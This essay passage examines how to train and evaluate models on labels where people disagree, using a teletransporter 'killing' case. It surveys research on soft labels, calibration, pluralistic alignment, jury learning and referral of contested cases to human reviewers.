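The engineers could train the model on these shares directly, or on one annotator's answer at a time, drawn at random. The training loss has the same minimum under both methods, but a model may get closer to it with one than with the other. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares the two.

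The model's 40% estimates how often philosophers choose the answer "death", not the probability that the traveller dies. If engineers instead trained a model on hospital records and it gave 40% for a type of stab wound, it would be estimating how often patients with that wound die. If the engineers switched from the whole 2020 survey to the leading departments, counting everyone who completed the survey, the target for "survival" would rise from 31% to 36%, although nothing about the trip had changed. The 25% includes people who were undecided or thought the question unclear, so it isn't the chance of a third outcome.

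This confusion can affect how engineers test a model. In the usual sense, a model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) explain why this test goes wrong if "correct" means matching the most common human answer. A model that gave "death" a probability of 40% would always match that answer on this case, so the test would count it as badly underconfident. Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with sentence pairs that had 100 human labels each. Using the exact human shares as predictions gave a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. They recommend comparing a model's probabilities with the human shares, which makes sense as long as nobody mistakes the shares for the chance of being right.

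Training on shares can help with cases where people disagree. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a model that looks for arguments with an unstated part. The model found 70.6% of the most disputed kind of argument when trained on shares, compared with 60.8% when trained on majority labels. The two versions also used different training objectives, so the shares may not explain all of the improvement, and the task was not a moral one.

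Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Such a model would be useful for simulating a survey, but a hospital system that worked this way would classify about 40 of 100 identical trips as deaths and about 35 as survivals, so a patient's treatment would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues agree that such randomness is undesirable when a system's behaviour needs tight control. Engineers can avoid it by treating the share of people who give each answer as information about disagreement and choosing the system's response separately.

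### Predicting disagreement without a survey

Collecting many labels for every difficult case is expensive, so the engineers might ask a language model to predict how people's judgments would split. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues tested this on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with 51,776 human judgments of whether someone had acted acceptably. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share. The two were close when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, and a panel of different models by about 30.

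Some of this gap is unavoidable. Each dilemma had about 32 judgments, and two random groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average. The models also read rewritten versions of the dilemmas people had judged, and the rewriting may have removed details that mattered. But Russo and colleagues found that for many dilemmas, even the best models gave the same answer almost every time, usually "acceptable".

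Asking a model to reason for longer may not help it predict disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the most disputed examples, the reasoning models better predicted the share of people who chose each label in only 9 of 50 comparisons. The reasoning models tended to respond as if everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way.

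The minority answer in these disputed examples always had between a third and a half of the labels, so guessing an even split every time would be off by at most 17 points. The best reasoning models were off by about 20 to 23 points on average, depending on the dataset, and the best ordinary models by 16 to 18. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels was off by 9 to 15 points on four of the five datasets and by 25 on the fifth, which covered hate speech. Both this study and Russo and colleagues' used models from early 2025 or before, so newer models may do better. Until someone shows that they do, the engineers would need to collect people's answers about the teletransporter.

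Developers may also remove some of the variety in a model's answers when they turn it into a chatbot. Training a model only to predict text rewards it for reproducing people's different views in proportion, for the same reason that log loss favours the 40/35/25 split. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to opinion questions with those of Americans, using a distance measure where 0 means identical shares. For one model, Gemma, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after chatbot training.

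### Choosing a jury

The share of annotators who choose each label doesn't show who disagrees or why. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a model to predict how each annotator would label a new example. The user chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system then repeatedly draws annotators who fit, predicts their votes and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to judge whether comments were toxic, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gave one rating for everyone.

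Someone could object that this lets the hospital choose the verdict by choosing the jury. If the system predicted a vote of seven to five for "death", replacing two jurors could reverse it. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, so the hospital can at least see how fragile the verdict is. Gordon and colleagues would also reply that a majority vote already relies on a jury, namely whoever happened to label the data, and that it is better to choose one openly.

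It would be hard to know which jurors to choose for the teletransporter case. Age, for example, is only weakly related to philosophers' answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with one another, which might separate people who judge by the mind from those who judge by the body. But both groups would judge ordinary killings the same way, so this method and jury learning would both need labels for some unusual cases, such as a patient who keeps his memories but gets a new brain.

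If the engineers do collect such labels, they should keep each person's answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted either the share of annotators who chose each label or each annotator's label. Some teams predicted the individual labels first and calculated the shares from them. An engineer can't do the reverse, because many different sets of individual answers could produce the same shares.

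### Giving experts more weight

Expertise is relevant to some labels. A cardiologist knows better than most people whether a patient's heart can be restarted, so a hospital should give the cardiologist's opinion more weight. Researchers can also estimate each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. However, if their method treats disagreement with other annotators as a sign of error, a careful person with a minority view will look unreliable.

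It is also unclear who the experts on the teletransporter are. In PhilPapers' 2020 survey, specialists' answers did not differ significantly from those of other philosophers. In some tasks, experience gives people relevant knowledge. For example, annotators from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets interpreted the tweets differently from graduate students. But nobody has used a teletransporter, and if somebody had, we would expect the replica to report that he had survived whether or not the original person had.

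A more defensible version would give weight to how well annotators understood the story, whatever answer they gave. The engineers could check whether each annotator realised that the machine destroys the body and that the replica has the traveller's memories. They could also copy a method used for one of the datasets in Leonardelli and colleagues' work, where four annotators explained their labels and then judged whether each label and explanation was valid, which helped to distinguish mistakes from legitimate disagreement. For example, answering "death" because you believe the replica remembers nothing would be a mistake about the case, but answering "death" because you believe a person needs their original brain would not.

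### Referring contested cases to people

The software could also send an example to a human reviewer when it predicts that annotators would disagree, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest. They measure disagreement by multiplying the share who would answer "yes" by the share who would answer "no", so it ranges from 0, when everyone agrees, to 0.25, when they are evenly divided. For philosophers who chose between "death" and "survival", disagreement is 0.53 × 0.47, or about 0.249. In the hate speech experiment, predicted disagreement averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority and 0.170 when it did not, so a reviewer who saw the posts with the highest predicted disagreement would catch many of the errors. But the model also made some errors on posts where it predicted that nearly everyone would agree.

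The teletransporter could produce an error of this kind. If the software had learned from ordinary killings that everybody judges by the body, it would confidently predict that everyone would call teletransportation killing, and it would never flag the case for review. The engineers would need to train it on some cases labelled as contested. Even then, the software would have difficulty recognising new ones. In Ni and colleagues' main tests, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for hate speech and only 0.23 for preferences between chatbot replies.

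Referral can help even if the reviewers are as divided as everyone else, because a reviewer can ask the patient what he thinks he is agreeing to, find out whether there is another way to treat him, and explain the decision to his family. The software could help by setting out the main answers. Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. One danger is false balance, where a view with little support looks as strong as its rivals. Showing the share of people who gave each answer would reduce that danger if the reviewer knew what the shares measured.

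### Labelling the facts instead

People who disagree about whether the traveller died may still agree about what the machine did. The engineers could replace the label "killing" with several narrower ones: whether the body was destroyed, whether anyone afterwards had the person's memories, and whether the person consented. The software could learn to recognise these facts, and the hospital could later apply its own rule about which ones matter.

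*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to be careful with this approach. The researchers wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments, such as a ban on meals with certain features. One group, who didn't know the rule, said whether each of three forbidden features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if someone reported any of them. Another group read the rule and said whether the example broke it. Twenty people in each group judged each of the 2,000 examples per topic.

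The factual labels produced more violations, though the two methods should have given the same results. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. People who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features, so the difference didn't arise just because the researchers treated the presence of any single feature as a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Models trained on the factual labels also found too many violations, and they lost about as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been random.

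If the same thing happened with killing, software that combined factual labels with a rule would label doctors' actions as killing more often than people would. The effect may be smaller here, because whether a machine destroyed someone's body is usually not a matter of degree, as a meal's high sugar content is. Balagopalan and colleagues generally found larger differences on examples whose factual features people disputed. But the other two labels are less clear. "Memories kept" may suggest that the replica really remembers the traveller's life, so "someone has matching apparent memories" would be more neutral. "Consent given" needs to specify whether the patient agreed to travel or to the destruction of his body.

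Factual labels also don't supply the rule. To find out which facts predict the judgment that someone was killed, the engineers would need to ask some people whether anyone had been killed and ask others only about the facts. This would show how people apply the word "killing", but a hospital might still have reasons to choose a different rule.

### Which method suits each reading

| Reading | Suitable method | New data needed |
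|---|---|---|
| Mind reading | Majority vote among people who understood the case | Judgments about someone with the old memories and a new brain, and what each annotator thinks the replica remembers |
| Body reading | Factual labels and a rule about the body | Direct judgments about killing, including cases that separate the brain from the rest of the body |
| Pluralist reading | Separate labels for separate concerns | The same people's answers about killing, debts, punishment and future pain |
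| Sceptical reading | Referral to people | Repeated answers from the same people, with trivial changes to the story |

On the mind and body readings, some answers are mistakes, so it makes sense to correct them instead of preserving them. But a majority vote corrects mistakes only if most people avoid them. A misleading story could lead most people to the wrong answer, and collecting more labels for the same story would only make the engineers more confident in that answer. The new data must therefore include checks on what people believed had happened and cases that separate the mind from the body.

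Pluralists think that one person can use both standards. Jury learning models differences between people, so putting that person in one group would hide their use of both standards. The software should learn each annotator's answers to each question separately, and the engineers should use only the answers about killing to train it on killing. Sorensen and colleagues' steerable model, which answers from a specified perspective, could be useful here if the user specified the concern instead of a group of people.

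The sceptical reading casts doubt even on the label distribution, because a stable 40% could be made up of different people each time. To check this, the engineers could ask the same people again a few weeks later, with the machine on Venus instead of Mars. If many changed their answers, the engineers would have no settled judgments to train on, and could only teach the software to refer the case to a person. If most gave the same answer both times, the sceptic would have to explain why a case so remote from ordinary life produced such consistent judgments.
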